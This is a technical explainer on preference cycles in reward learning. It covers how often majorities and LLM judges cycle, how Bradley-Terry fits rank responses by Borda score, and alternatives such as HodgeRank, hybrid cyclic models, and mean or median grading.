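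With plain vote margins, the cycle sum can also show that some raters were inconsistent. A vote counts as 1 if it follows the loop and −1 if it goes against it. A rater with a consistent order and no ties contributes 1 or −1 to the cycle sum, while a rater whose own votes cycle contributes 3 or −3. If the same raters judge all three pairs and the pooled cycle sum is greater than 1, at least one of them was inconsistent. The three raters in the example reach exactly 1, the maximum for consistent raters.

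### The same raters on three scales

The table shows the three raters' average margins when they report full grades, plain votes, or one of two labels for how strong a preference is. A gap of up to 5 points is labeled "slightly better" and counts as 1, and a larger gap is labeled "much better" and counts as 2.

| What the raters report | A over B | B over C | C over A | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
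| Full grades | −2/3 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Votes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| "Slightly" or "much" | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Full grades always pass the test if every rater grades every response. The average difference between two responses then equals the difference between their average grades, so each response's average grade works as its score. For the three raters, these averages are 5 for A, 5.67 for B and 4.67 for C.

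This guarantee can fail when different raters judge different pairs, as often happens in practice. Suppose Rater 1 grades only A and B, Rater 2 only B and C, and Rater 3 only C and A. The margins are then 3, 6 and 5, which add up to 14. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the grades, because each rater happened to see a pair on which their preference follows the loop. With many raters assigned to pairs at random, these accidents would average out and the cycle sum would approach zero.

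Labels can make the cycle sum nonzero even when every rater judges every pair. Suppose Rater 1 prefers A to B by 3 points, B to C by 7 and A to C by 10. The labels turn these gaps into 1, 2 and 2, because "much better" covers both 7 and 10. Rater 1 alone then contributes 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 to the cycle sum, whereas the original gaps would contribute 3 + 7 − 10 = 0. A rater's contribution is zero for all possible grades only if the reported number is proportional to the gap.

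The labels do shrink the cyclic part. Subtracting a third of the cycle sum from each margin leaves margins that scores can reproduce. For the votes, this leaves only zeros, so their margins are entirely cyclic. For the labels, it leaves −2/9, 4/9 and −2/9, and the cyclic part makes up a third of the margins' total squared size. The majority cycle is gone, but scores still can't match the labels' margins, because A would have to score the same as both B and C while B scores higher than C.

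Labels don't always help in this way, and they can add a cyclic part that the votes did not have. Suppose one rater gives A, B and C the grades 10, 7 and 0, and another gives them 1, 5 and 9. Their votes cancel on every pair, so the cycle sum is zero. With labels, the margins are 0, 1/2 and 0, so the cycle sum is 1/2. Finer scales reduce the risk. If raters rounded every gap to the nearest step of an evenly spaced scale with no top label, each margin would be off by at most half a step and the cycle sum by at most one and a half steps.

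When raters choose with some randomness, their votes fall between these cases. If the three raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula with their grades as utilities, the majorities around the loop would be 65, 67 and 66 percent, so the cycle would remain. If all their preferences were a hundred times weaker, the logistic curve would be almost straight over the range of their grade differences. The votes would then follow the average grades, and the cycle would disappear.

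### How likely cycles are under random rankings

Social choice theorists have long calculated how often majorities would cycle if people ranked alternatives at random. The usual assumption, called impartial culture, is that each person is equally likely to hold any order, independently of everyone else. With three raters and three responses, a cycle needs one rater for each of the three orders around a loop, as in the running example. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 percent. As the number of raters grows, the probability approaches the classical figure for three alternatives:

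$$\frac14 - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13 \approx 8.8\%$$

In a large group, the three vote margins are close to normally distributed, with a correlation of −1/3 between any two of them. The formula gives the probability that all three point the same way around the loop. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) assumes instead that every way of dividing a large group among the six orders is equally likely, and finds a probability of 1/16 (6.25 percent). Neither assumption allows for raters generally preferring one response to another.

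With more responses there are more trios that might cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that for $n$ responses and any number of raters from three up,

$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The quantity that grows is the number of responses, while the number of raters can stay at three. The result holds under impartial culture and also under the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. Each rater fills first place by a lottery in which a response's chance is proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. All the weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

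Under impartial culture, trios that share no responses cycle independently of one another. With three raters, each trio has a 17/18 chance of avoiding a cycle, so the chance that 100 such trios all avoid one is about 0.3 percent. A set of 300 responses can be divided into 100 such trios, so it almost certainly contains a cycle, even though the chance for any particular trio is still 1 in 18.

Under the Luce model, a rater puts a response with weight $\lambda$ above one with weight $\lambda'$ with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda')$. For a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, as the number of raters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to prefer the higher-weight response in every pair, which rules out a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* mistakenly describes the theorem as saying that a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of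 raters grows.

The theorem assumes that all raters draw their rankings from the same distribution, so its cycles come from the chance make-up of a limited panel. It doesn't show whether the preferences of a whole population cycle, which depends on how people actually disagree.

Liu, Long and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner (a response that a majority prefers to each of the others) becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the probability of having one is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. Cycles can occur even when there is a Condorcet winner, because the responses it beats can form one.

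### How often people's preferences cycle

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in several large collections of real rankings. They found one in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections, but in only 74 percent of 22,309 polls from an online voting service. Not all of the remaining polls had cycles, because a tie can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. Ties are much more likely in small polls, and the online polls that had a winner averaged only 33 ballots.

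Both American exceptions were real cycles. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Resnick beat Manigo by 557. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, the narrowest margin in the cycle was 15 votes.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a broader collection, including results from the Tour de France and Formula 1, and its figures can be used to separate ties from cycles. In 86 percent of its elections, one candidate beat all the others. In another 8 percent, some candidate never lost but tied at least once. In the remaining 6 percent, every candidate lost to someone, which is possible only if there is a cycle. For rankings of cities, that share was 35 percent. These are minimum rates, because a cycle can also occur among the candidates below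 a winner. They suggest that cycles are rare in political elections but can be common in other subjects, so a developer can't assume that the low rates from political elections apply elsewhere.

*TASTE* (2026) reports how often cycles occurred when designers compared AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, such as typography and color accuracy. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in 21.1 percent of cases. The observed rate was no higher than that on any criterion and significantly lower on four. The paper concludes that the designers shared a weak common order, with individual noise, and didn't split into factions, which would have raised the rate.

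The argument applies only to factions whose orders rotate, as the three raters' orders do. If 60 percent of designers held one order and 40 percent held its reverse, the larger group would win every pair and there would be no cycle. Raters can therefore disagree deeply even when cycles are rare.

### How often AI judges cycle

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters, and researchers have measured how often their preferences cycle. Because a single judge makes all the comparisons, these cycles cannot come from disagreement between raters.

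Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older OpenAI models compare three responses to each of many instructions. GPT-4-Turbo cycled on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, depending on which models had written the responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo cycled on 21 to 23 percent, not far below the 25 percent expected from random choices. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates on long answers to questions of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

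*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard measure, the Cycle Incidence Rate, which is the share of prompts for which a judge's verdicts on four responses contain at least one cycle. The rate was 5.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Because four responses form four trios, the same percentage implies a lower rate per trio here than in the study by Xu and colleagues. A judge that decided each pair by coin flip would produce a cycle on 62.5 percent of prompts.

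The share of documents with at least one cycle depends heavily on the number of responses compared. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports on four judges comparing summaries by eight systems. The average rate of violations was between 0.8 and 4.1 percent, but on fluency, one of the criteria, one judge had at least one violation in 66.7 percent of documents. The paper cites this as evidence that averages hide large differences between documents. But eight summaries form 56 trios, and if each trio independently had a 2 percent chance of cycling, 68 percent of documents would contain a cycle, so the high figure alone doesn't show that some documents are harder to judge than others.

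A judge can also lower its Cycle Incidence Rate by declaring more ties. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave one judge four sets of instructions, the set with the lowest rate (2.3 percent) also had the lowest accuracy (76.8 percent), and the set with the highest rate (6.7 percent) had the highest accuracy (85.7 percent). The researchers explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle.

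Some cycles come from position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response because it comes first or second. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Llama 4's choices on one set of moral dilemmas fitted a consistent ranking of moral principles, but they cycled when the researchers swapped the order of the two situations. Xu and colleagues found more cycles where position mattered more. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both orders reduced cycles by 17 to 44 percent compared with a random order. Yet some cycles remained on instructions where swapping the responses changed none of the verdicts, so position bias can't be the only cause.

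GPT-4-Turbo's preferences cycled most often when all three responses came from models of similar quality. This fits Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that rankings may be reliable on a coarse scale but not among close neighbors. Diners might all prefer caviar and truffles to hamburgers and hot dogs but have no settled order within either group.

Pooling over many prompts also removed the majority cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. The sizes of the margins still didn't fit a single set of scores. GPT-4-Turbo, itself one of the models compared, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. Pooling over prompts therefore helps with ranking models, but it helps less with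 training a reward model, which has to score the responses to each prompt.

More capable models seem to cycle less. Across 20 models choosing between options based on Quora questions, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Without the six models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. So the trend may partly reflect weaker position bias in more capable models.

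### Removing cycles as noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues regard most of a judge's cycles as random errors and propose removing them before training. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, has the judge compare every pair of responses to a prompt. It then uses a fast approximation to look for the order of responses that contradicts the fewest verdicts, and deletes the verdicts that contradict that order. Each response's score is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

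Errors tend to take part in more cycles than correct verdicts. If a judge wrongly puts the worst of ten responses above the best, that verdict can form a cycle with each of the eight responses in between. A correct verdict can form a cycle only if the judge made a mistake elsewhere. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and a known true order, 85 percent of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20 percent of all verdicts.

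A 14-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 52.9 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 51.6 percent when trained on each response's share of wins and 52.5 percent when trained on scores fitted by the method of Jiang and colleagues. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that deleting verdicts is better than fitting scores to all of them.

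The simulations assume that a true order exists, and the three raters show what can happen when it doesn't. Deleting any one of their three majority preferences leaves a consistent order, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which one the method deletes. If it deletes the preference for C over A, A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1. This discards a preference that two of the three raters hold and puts A first, although B has the highest average grade. Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed the method for a single AI judge, and they acknowledge that it may wrongly filter out valid preferences when cycles are genuine.

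Other researchers try to preserve cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trains a preference model with separate parts for an overall order and for cycles. The researchers tested it on cases built from a dataset that rates responses on several qualities. In each case, three responses cycle and a fourth beats them all. The model first learned to recognize the best response, raising its accuracy from about 50 to 75 percent, and then learned the cycle, reaching 100 percent. A model can therefore learn cycles when they are present, but because the cases were constructed, the test doesn't measure how often real preferences cycle.

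The case for treating cycles as errors is fairly strong for a single AI judge, because cycles become more common when the judge is weaker, the responses are closer in quality, or their position has more effect on the judge's choices. But a judge that weighs several qualities may also cycle for the reason Tversky's participants did. The case is much weaker for pooled human judgments, because raters who are each consistent may disagree with one another. To check this, a developer has to record who made each judgment and have at least some raters compare all three pairs in a trio.

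## What a single fitted score does with a cycle

A Bradley-Terry fit gives every response a score whether or not the pooled votes cycle, and you can't tell from the scores whether they do. The scores still follow a rule. If the developer has unlimited votes and lets each response take any score, the scores put the responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

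### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

Take one prompt, and suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution $D$. Let $p(y,z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and count a response against itself as one half. The Borda score of a response is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn rival:

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,p(y,z)$$

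The Bradley-Terry fit chooses the scores $r$ that minimize

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,p(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, the slope of $L$ with respect to every score is zero. Each response appears in the sum both as the winner and as the loser of a pair. Since $\log\sigma(t)$ has slope $1-\sigma(t)$, and $p(z,y) = 1-p(y,z)$, the two kinds of term combine into

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - p(y,z)\Big]$$

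Setting this to zero gives

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which $y$ wins in the data, and the right side is the rate that the fitted scores predict. The right side equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t-r(z))$. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with $t$ because $\sigma$ does. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

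The proof doesn't assume that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between actual and predicted wins back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and credit Anderson and colleagues with the general statement for votes of any kind. In practice, developers often add a small penalty on large scores, because a response that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalty leaves the order unchanged, because it adds a multiple of $r(y)$ to the right side of the equation, which still increases with the score.

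In the vote cycle, each of the three responses wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other. If the developer draws all three equally often, every Borda score is 0.5 and the fit gives A, B and C the same score. It predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one. Raters who were indifferent among the three would have produced the same scores.

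A Borda ranking can also depart from the majority when there is no cycle. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B beats C unanimously. With even sampling, the Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C, so the fit puts B first. Some would call this a sensible compromise, because nobody ranks B last and two of the five raters rank A last. But ranking by Borda score can reduce raters' welfare, and it lets them gain by misreporting their preferences.

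### How sampling and near-duplicates decide the winner

The Borda score depends on the distribution $D$, so a developer can change the ranking by changing how often each response comes up, even if no rater's preferences change. Suppose B fills half of the places in the comparisons and A and C fill a quarter each, as could easily happen if the developer draws responses from a language model that produces B half the time. Meeting B often now helps A, which beats B, and hurts C, which loses to B. The table shows the result and the policy produced by training from that model with $\beta = 0.1$.

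| | Borda score, even sampling | Borda score, B drawn half the time | Fitted score, B drawn half the time | Share of responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 71% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 27% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.17 | 2% |

A small difference in Borda scores results in a policy that almost never produces C, even though two of the three raters prefer C to A.

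*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a more general account of how sampling affects the scores. It shows that the Bradley-Terry loss is, apart from a constant, an average over pairs of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual split of votes and the split that the scores predict. Each pair is weighted by how often raters compare it. When some set of scores fits every pair exactly, the weights don't matter, because the divergence can be zero for every pair. With a cycle, some pairs must fit badly, and the weights determine which ones.

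In the extreme case, raters never compare C with A. Scores of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C then fit the other two pairs perfectly. These scores predict that 80 percent of raters prefer A to C, but only 33 percent do, and the developer could not detect the error from the collected data.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that rules out cycles. If the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate sources, the data always fit a Bradley-Terry model. This could happen if a developer pairs a strong model's outputs with a weak model's and labels the strong model's as preferred. A response's fitted score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the source of preferred responses produces it to how often the other source does. Because this method always produces consistent data, the developer can't infer from that consistency whether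 raters' preferences would cycle.

Near-duplicates have the same effect as uneven sampling. Suppose the pool contains a fourth response, B′, that differs from B by one synonym, and raters treat the two alike. If the developer draws all four equally often, B and B′ together make up half of the draws. The Borda scores are again 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46, so adding a copy of B has helped A. This can easily arise in practice because language models tend to phrase the same answer in many slightly different ways. Someone who can add responses to the pool can also promote A deliberately by submitting paraphrases of B.

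Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. They describe each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, so that similar texts lie close together. The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the pool. The fit multiplies the loss for each pair of responses $y$ and $z$ by $w(y)\,w(z)$.

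In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and fourth share 0.42. The fourth response takes most of its weight from the third, which it resembles. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy barely changes the resulting scores, provided that raters' preferences vary smoothly over the space. The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda score. If B and B′ each get a sixth of the weight and A and C each get a third, the three raters' responses tie again.

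The researchers tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same score on both datasets. The researchers designed this test to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The method also requires someone to choose the embedding and the boundaries of the space. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in an embedding, although raters would judge them very differently.

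### Taking the majority's label first

Some developers have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice as the label. Every $p(y,z)$ then becomes 0 or 1, and with even sampling the Borda score measures how many rivals a response beats. Ranking by that number is Copeland's rule, another classical voting method. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this equivalence and recommend the method because a response that majorities prefer to every rival always ranks first. For the five raters above, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A moves to the top.

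Copeland's rule doesn't resolve the three raters' cycle, since each response beats one rival and all three tie. It also makes the result more sensitive to sampling, because majority labels treat each narrow majority as unanimous. If B fills half of the places, the Borda scores computed from these labels are 0.63, 0.50 and 0.38, and the gaps between the fitted scores are about three times as large as before.

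Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. Developers usually pay only one rater to judge each pair, so the labels are 0 or 1, and the fit finds any response that wins all its comparisons. But one rater's vote may differ from the majority's. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair in the cycle. The three labels form a loop a third of the time. Otherwise they form a consistent order, with A, B and C equally likely to come first. The developer would then see a clear winner, but only because of which rater happened to judge each pair. A reward model that pools such votes over many similar prompts would recover the two-to-one splits and therefore the Borda ranking.

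### Least squares for graded comparisons

Graded comparisons give a margin for each pair, and a developer can fit scores to those margins directly. Jiang and colleagues call their method HodgeRank, after the mathematical theory it uses. It chooses the scores $s$ that minimize

$$\sum_{\{y,z\}} w(y,z)\,\big(s(y)-s(z)-m(y,z)\big)^2$$

where $m(y,z)$ is the average margin of $y$ over $z$ and $w(y,z)$ is the number of raters who compared the two. Finding the order that contradicts the fewest judgments soon becomes infeasible as responses are added, but this problem requires only solving a set of linear equations. If raters compare every pair equally often and the scores add up to zero, the solution is simple. Each response's score is its average margin over all $n$ responses, itself included:

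$$s(y) = \frac1n\sum_z m(y,z)$$

With plain votes this gives the same order as the Borda score, so HodgeRank extends Borda's rule to graded and incomplete data.

With the three raters' "slightly" and "much" labels, the only nonzero margin was 2/3 for B over C. B's score is therefore (0 + 0 + 2/3)/3 = 2/9, C's is −2/9 and A's is 0. These scores leave a residual of 2/9 on every pair, always in the direction of the loop. The table shows the same calculation for all three formats.

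| What the raters report | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Left over on each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grades | −1/9 | 5/9 | −4/9 | 0 |
| Votes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "Slightly" or "much" | 0 | 2/9 | −2/9 | 2/9 |

Two levels of strength were enough here to recover the order of the average grades, B, A, C, which the votes had hidden completely.

Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the scores. The part of the margins that the scores account for is orthogonal to the remainder, so the squared sizes of the two add up to the squared size of the margins. A developer could compute the remainder's share of this total for each prompt, use the scores where the share is small, and look more closely where it is large.

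A large remainder doesn't by itself show which pair is at fault or whether the cause is a coarse scale, disagreement or mistakes. The remainders around a loop must add up to the cycle sum whatever the scores are, and the fit only affects how that sum is divided among the pairs. If raters compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, 2/15 would remain on that pair and 4/15 on each of the others, but the total would still be 2/3.

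Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the absolute errors instead of the squared ones, which makes the scores less sensitive to a few extreme margins. But this doesn't give a unique set of scores for a single loop. Tying all three responses leaves a total error of 2/3, and so does tying A with B and putting C 2/3 of a point below them.

When some pairs have no data, the remainder splits further into a part from loops of three and a part from longer loops, which Jiang and colleagues call harmonic. Suppose raters compare four responses only in the pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A, and prefer the first in each pair by one point. These comparisons contain no loop of three, but the margins still contradict one another and the best-fitting scores are all zero. Comparing A with C would create two triangles whose cycle sums always add up to 4, so the contradiction would remain. The comparison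 would only show how much of the contradiction lies in each triangle.

### Learning the cyclic part

HodgeRank measures the cyclic part of the preferences but leaves it out of the scores. The two-part preference model of *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, called the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, uses both parts to predict preferences. It gives each response a score $r(y)$ and also a vector $v(y)$ of length one, and predicts the log-odds that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ as

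$$r(y) - r(z) + v(y)^{\top} W\, v(z)$$

The matrix $W$ changes sign when transposed, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the whole expression. In the simplest version, each vector is a point on a circle, and the last term is a constant times the sine of the angle from $y$ to $z$. If A, B and C sit 120 degrees apart, each beats the next by the same amount. With equal scores and a constant of 0.8, the model predicts the three raters' two-to-one majorities.

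An earlier design, the General Preference Model, used only the cyclic term. If responses are placed on a circle, each one beats those in the half circle ahead of it. Responses that all fit in a half circle can't form a cycle, so no response on the circle can beat every member of a cycle. Extra dimensions help, but the paper proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, no single response can beat every member of some cycles. The separate score solves this problem because the cyclic term has a limited size, so a large enough score outweighs it.

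One language model produces all the parts and processes each response once. One output layer computes the score and another computes the vector. A third uses only the prompt to set the strength of the cyclic term, since preferences may cycle more on some prompts than others. The model trains on ordinary binary choices with the usual logistic loss. The test benchmark was RewardBench 2, where most tasks involve picking the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the best version of each design.

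| Language model | Bradley-Terry | Cyclic term only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The gains are about one percentage point, no larger than the effect of some design details. In one Llama version, letting the vectors have any length raised the average from 70.67 to 71.25, higher than the average of any full hybrid model. The test also can't show that the model has captured real cycles, since a single score is enough to pick the best of four responses. The extra flexibility may help for some other reason.

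The two parts also separate less cleanly in training than in theory. The cyclic term for each response should average to zero over all rivals, which requires the vectors to average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic term favored some responses over rivals in general and captured some of the overall preference that the score should capture. The size of the cyclic term is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

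The researchers also trained chat models on the hybrid model's predictions, starting with only the score and gradually adding the cyclic term. With Gemma as the preference model, the chat model reached a win rate of 46.8 percent on Arena-Hard, as decided by AI judges. Models trained by a similar method without the gradual schedule reached 40.9 percent with Bradley-Terry preferences and 42.1 percent with the cyclic term alone, also as decided by AI judges. Part of the improvement came from the schedule.

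### Richer representations and consistent scores

So far every response could have its own score. A real reward model computes the score from its internal representation of the response, and two responses with the same representation must get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies how this affects cycles. Let $\tilde p(y,z)$ be the average vote share over all pairs that the representation can't tell apart from $y$ and $z$. The reward model's excess loss, compared with a model that knows every vote share exactly, is then the sum of two averages over pairs:

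$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

The embedding loss measures what the representation fails to distinguish, and the agreement cost measures how far the preferences it still captures are from fitting any set of scores.

The paper's example has the same vote shares as the three raters. If the representation distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the best scores are all equal and the agreement cost is 0.038. If it can't distinguish A from C, their opposite results against B average out to an even split, which hides the cycle. The agreement cost then falls to zero, and the embedding loss rises to 0.038. A low agreement cost is therefore not evidence that raters agree, because the reward model may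 be unable to represent the differences they disagree about.

The paper proves that larger cycle sums force a larger agreement cost. In this example, the guaranteed minimum for this cost is 0.012, about a third of its true value. The paper also proves that as the representation gets richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound related to cycles rises. The researchers conclude that a representation of intermediate size may be best. In experiments with synthetic data and people's ratings of jokes and types of sushi, total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate size.

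Cycles alone can't explain that last result. A reward model with a richer representation can still give A and C the same score, so its lowest possible total loss is never higher than with the coarser one. In the example, the total is 0.038 either way. If the total rises in practice, the cause must be something else, such as too little data or an imperfect fit. Richer representations reveal more cycles, but that alone isn't a reason to avoid them.

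Cycles can cause a more practical problem when training is repeated. Developers often collect new comparisons from the latest policy and fit the scores again. In the earlier example, where B made up half of the responses, training produced a policy that gave A 71 percent of the time. If raters now compare responses from that policy, C has the highest Borda score (0.57, against 0.54 for A and 0.39 for B) because it beats A, the most common response. The next round of training therefore favors C, and the policy can keep moving around the cycle. The paper proves that this process can settle only where the reward model gives the same score to everything the policy produces. For the three raters, an even split among A, B and C is such a point.

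### When the score must be linear in fixed features

Some developers keep a language model's representation fixed and train only a final layer. The score of a response $y$ is then $\theta\cdot\phi(y)$, a weighted sum of fixed features $\phi(y)$, and training chooses only the weights $\theta$. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that such a fit can give a response a lower score than one that every rater ranks below it. This can't happen when each response has its own score and all raters rank consistently, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score.

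Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a small example. With numbers filled in, it has one rater, so every preference is unanimous, and three responses with two features each, P at (1, 0), Q at (0, 0) and R at (−0.01, 0.01). The rater's utility is a tenth of the first feature plus the second, which gives 0.1 for P, 0 for Q and 0.009 for R. The rater therefore prefers P to R and R to Q. Suppose $\theta$ must have length one. Two of the three comparisons involve P and depend almost entirely on the first feature, so the fit puts nearly all the weight there. R then scores about −0.01, below Q's 0. Ranking R above Q would take more weight on the second feature, which would worsen the fit on the two comparisons with P by more than it improved the fit on R and Q.

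With several raters, nobody has to impose the limit on length. When raters disagree about a pair, the fit penalizes a large gap in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest thinking of the raters as written principles instead of people. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward. They prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible scores, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters have a limited size.

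Their fix is to change the data. If the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, no comparison is outweighed by the others, and under some further assumptions a linear score agrees with every unanimous preference. It can still contradict a consistent majority. Real comparisons are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so the result is mainly a reason to balance or reweight them.

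Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead keep the data unchanged and add a separate correction to each response's score. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear score can only rank them in that order or its reverse, but adding a correction of 1.001 to the middle response can rank it first. The method searches for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous and every majority preference by a fixed margin. New responses have no correction, so a second version also penalizes the linear part for each pair it gets wrong on its own. On data from a study of deliberation, the linear part of this version violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

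When majority preferences cycle, no correction can satisfy them all, so Nasipuri and colleagues first drop enough of them to break every cycle, while keeping all the unanimous ones. For the three raters, an arbitrary tie-break again decides the order.

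## Averages and medians of absolute grades

If raters give every response an absolute grade, a developer can combine each response's grades into one number and rank the responses by that number. Such a ranking can't contain a cycle. The developer still has to choose how to combine the grades, and the two usual choices, the mean and the median, can favor different responses.

### Range voting and majority judgment

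The mean rule, which voting theorists call range voting, gives each response its average grade. If $g_i(y)$ is the grade that rater $i$ gives to response $y$, the score is

$$\bar g(y) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i(y)$$

The median rule sorts the grades and takes the middle one. Balinski and Laraki call this the majority grade, and their voting system majority judgment, in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007). With an even number of raters, they take the lower of the two middle grades. This favors agreement, so grades of 5 and 6 beat grades of 2 and 9.

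When two responses have the same majority grade, majority judgment removes one copy of that grade from each and recomputes, repeating this until the majority grades differ. For example, a response graded 6, 7 and 8 ties with one graded 3, 7 and 10. Removing the 7s leaves 6 and 8 against 3 and 10. The new majority grades are 6 and 3, so the first response, whose grades are closer together, wins. Only responses with identical grades stay tied.

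The table applies both rules to the three raters. The last two columns show the policy that results from using each score as the reward, with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives all three responses equally often.

| | Grades | Mean | Median | Share of responses, mean as reward | Share of responses, median as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 27% | 11% |
| B | 7, 10, 0 | 5.67 | 7 | 53% | 84% |
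| C | 0, 4, 10 | 4.67 | 4 | 20% | 4% |

B wins under both rules, but the medians lie further apart and produce a much more lopsided policy.

A developer may train a reward model on individual grades without computing a mean or a median. The choice between them then depends on the loss. *Deepest Voting* (Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues, 2021) places both rules in a family of rules that select the most central point among the voters' grades. The mean minimizes the total squared distance to the grades, and the median minimizes the total absolute distance. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on squared errors therefore leads to the mean, and training on absolute errors leads to the median.

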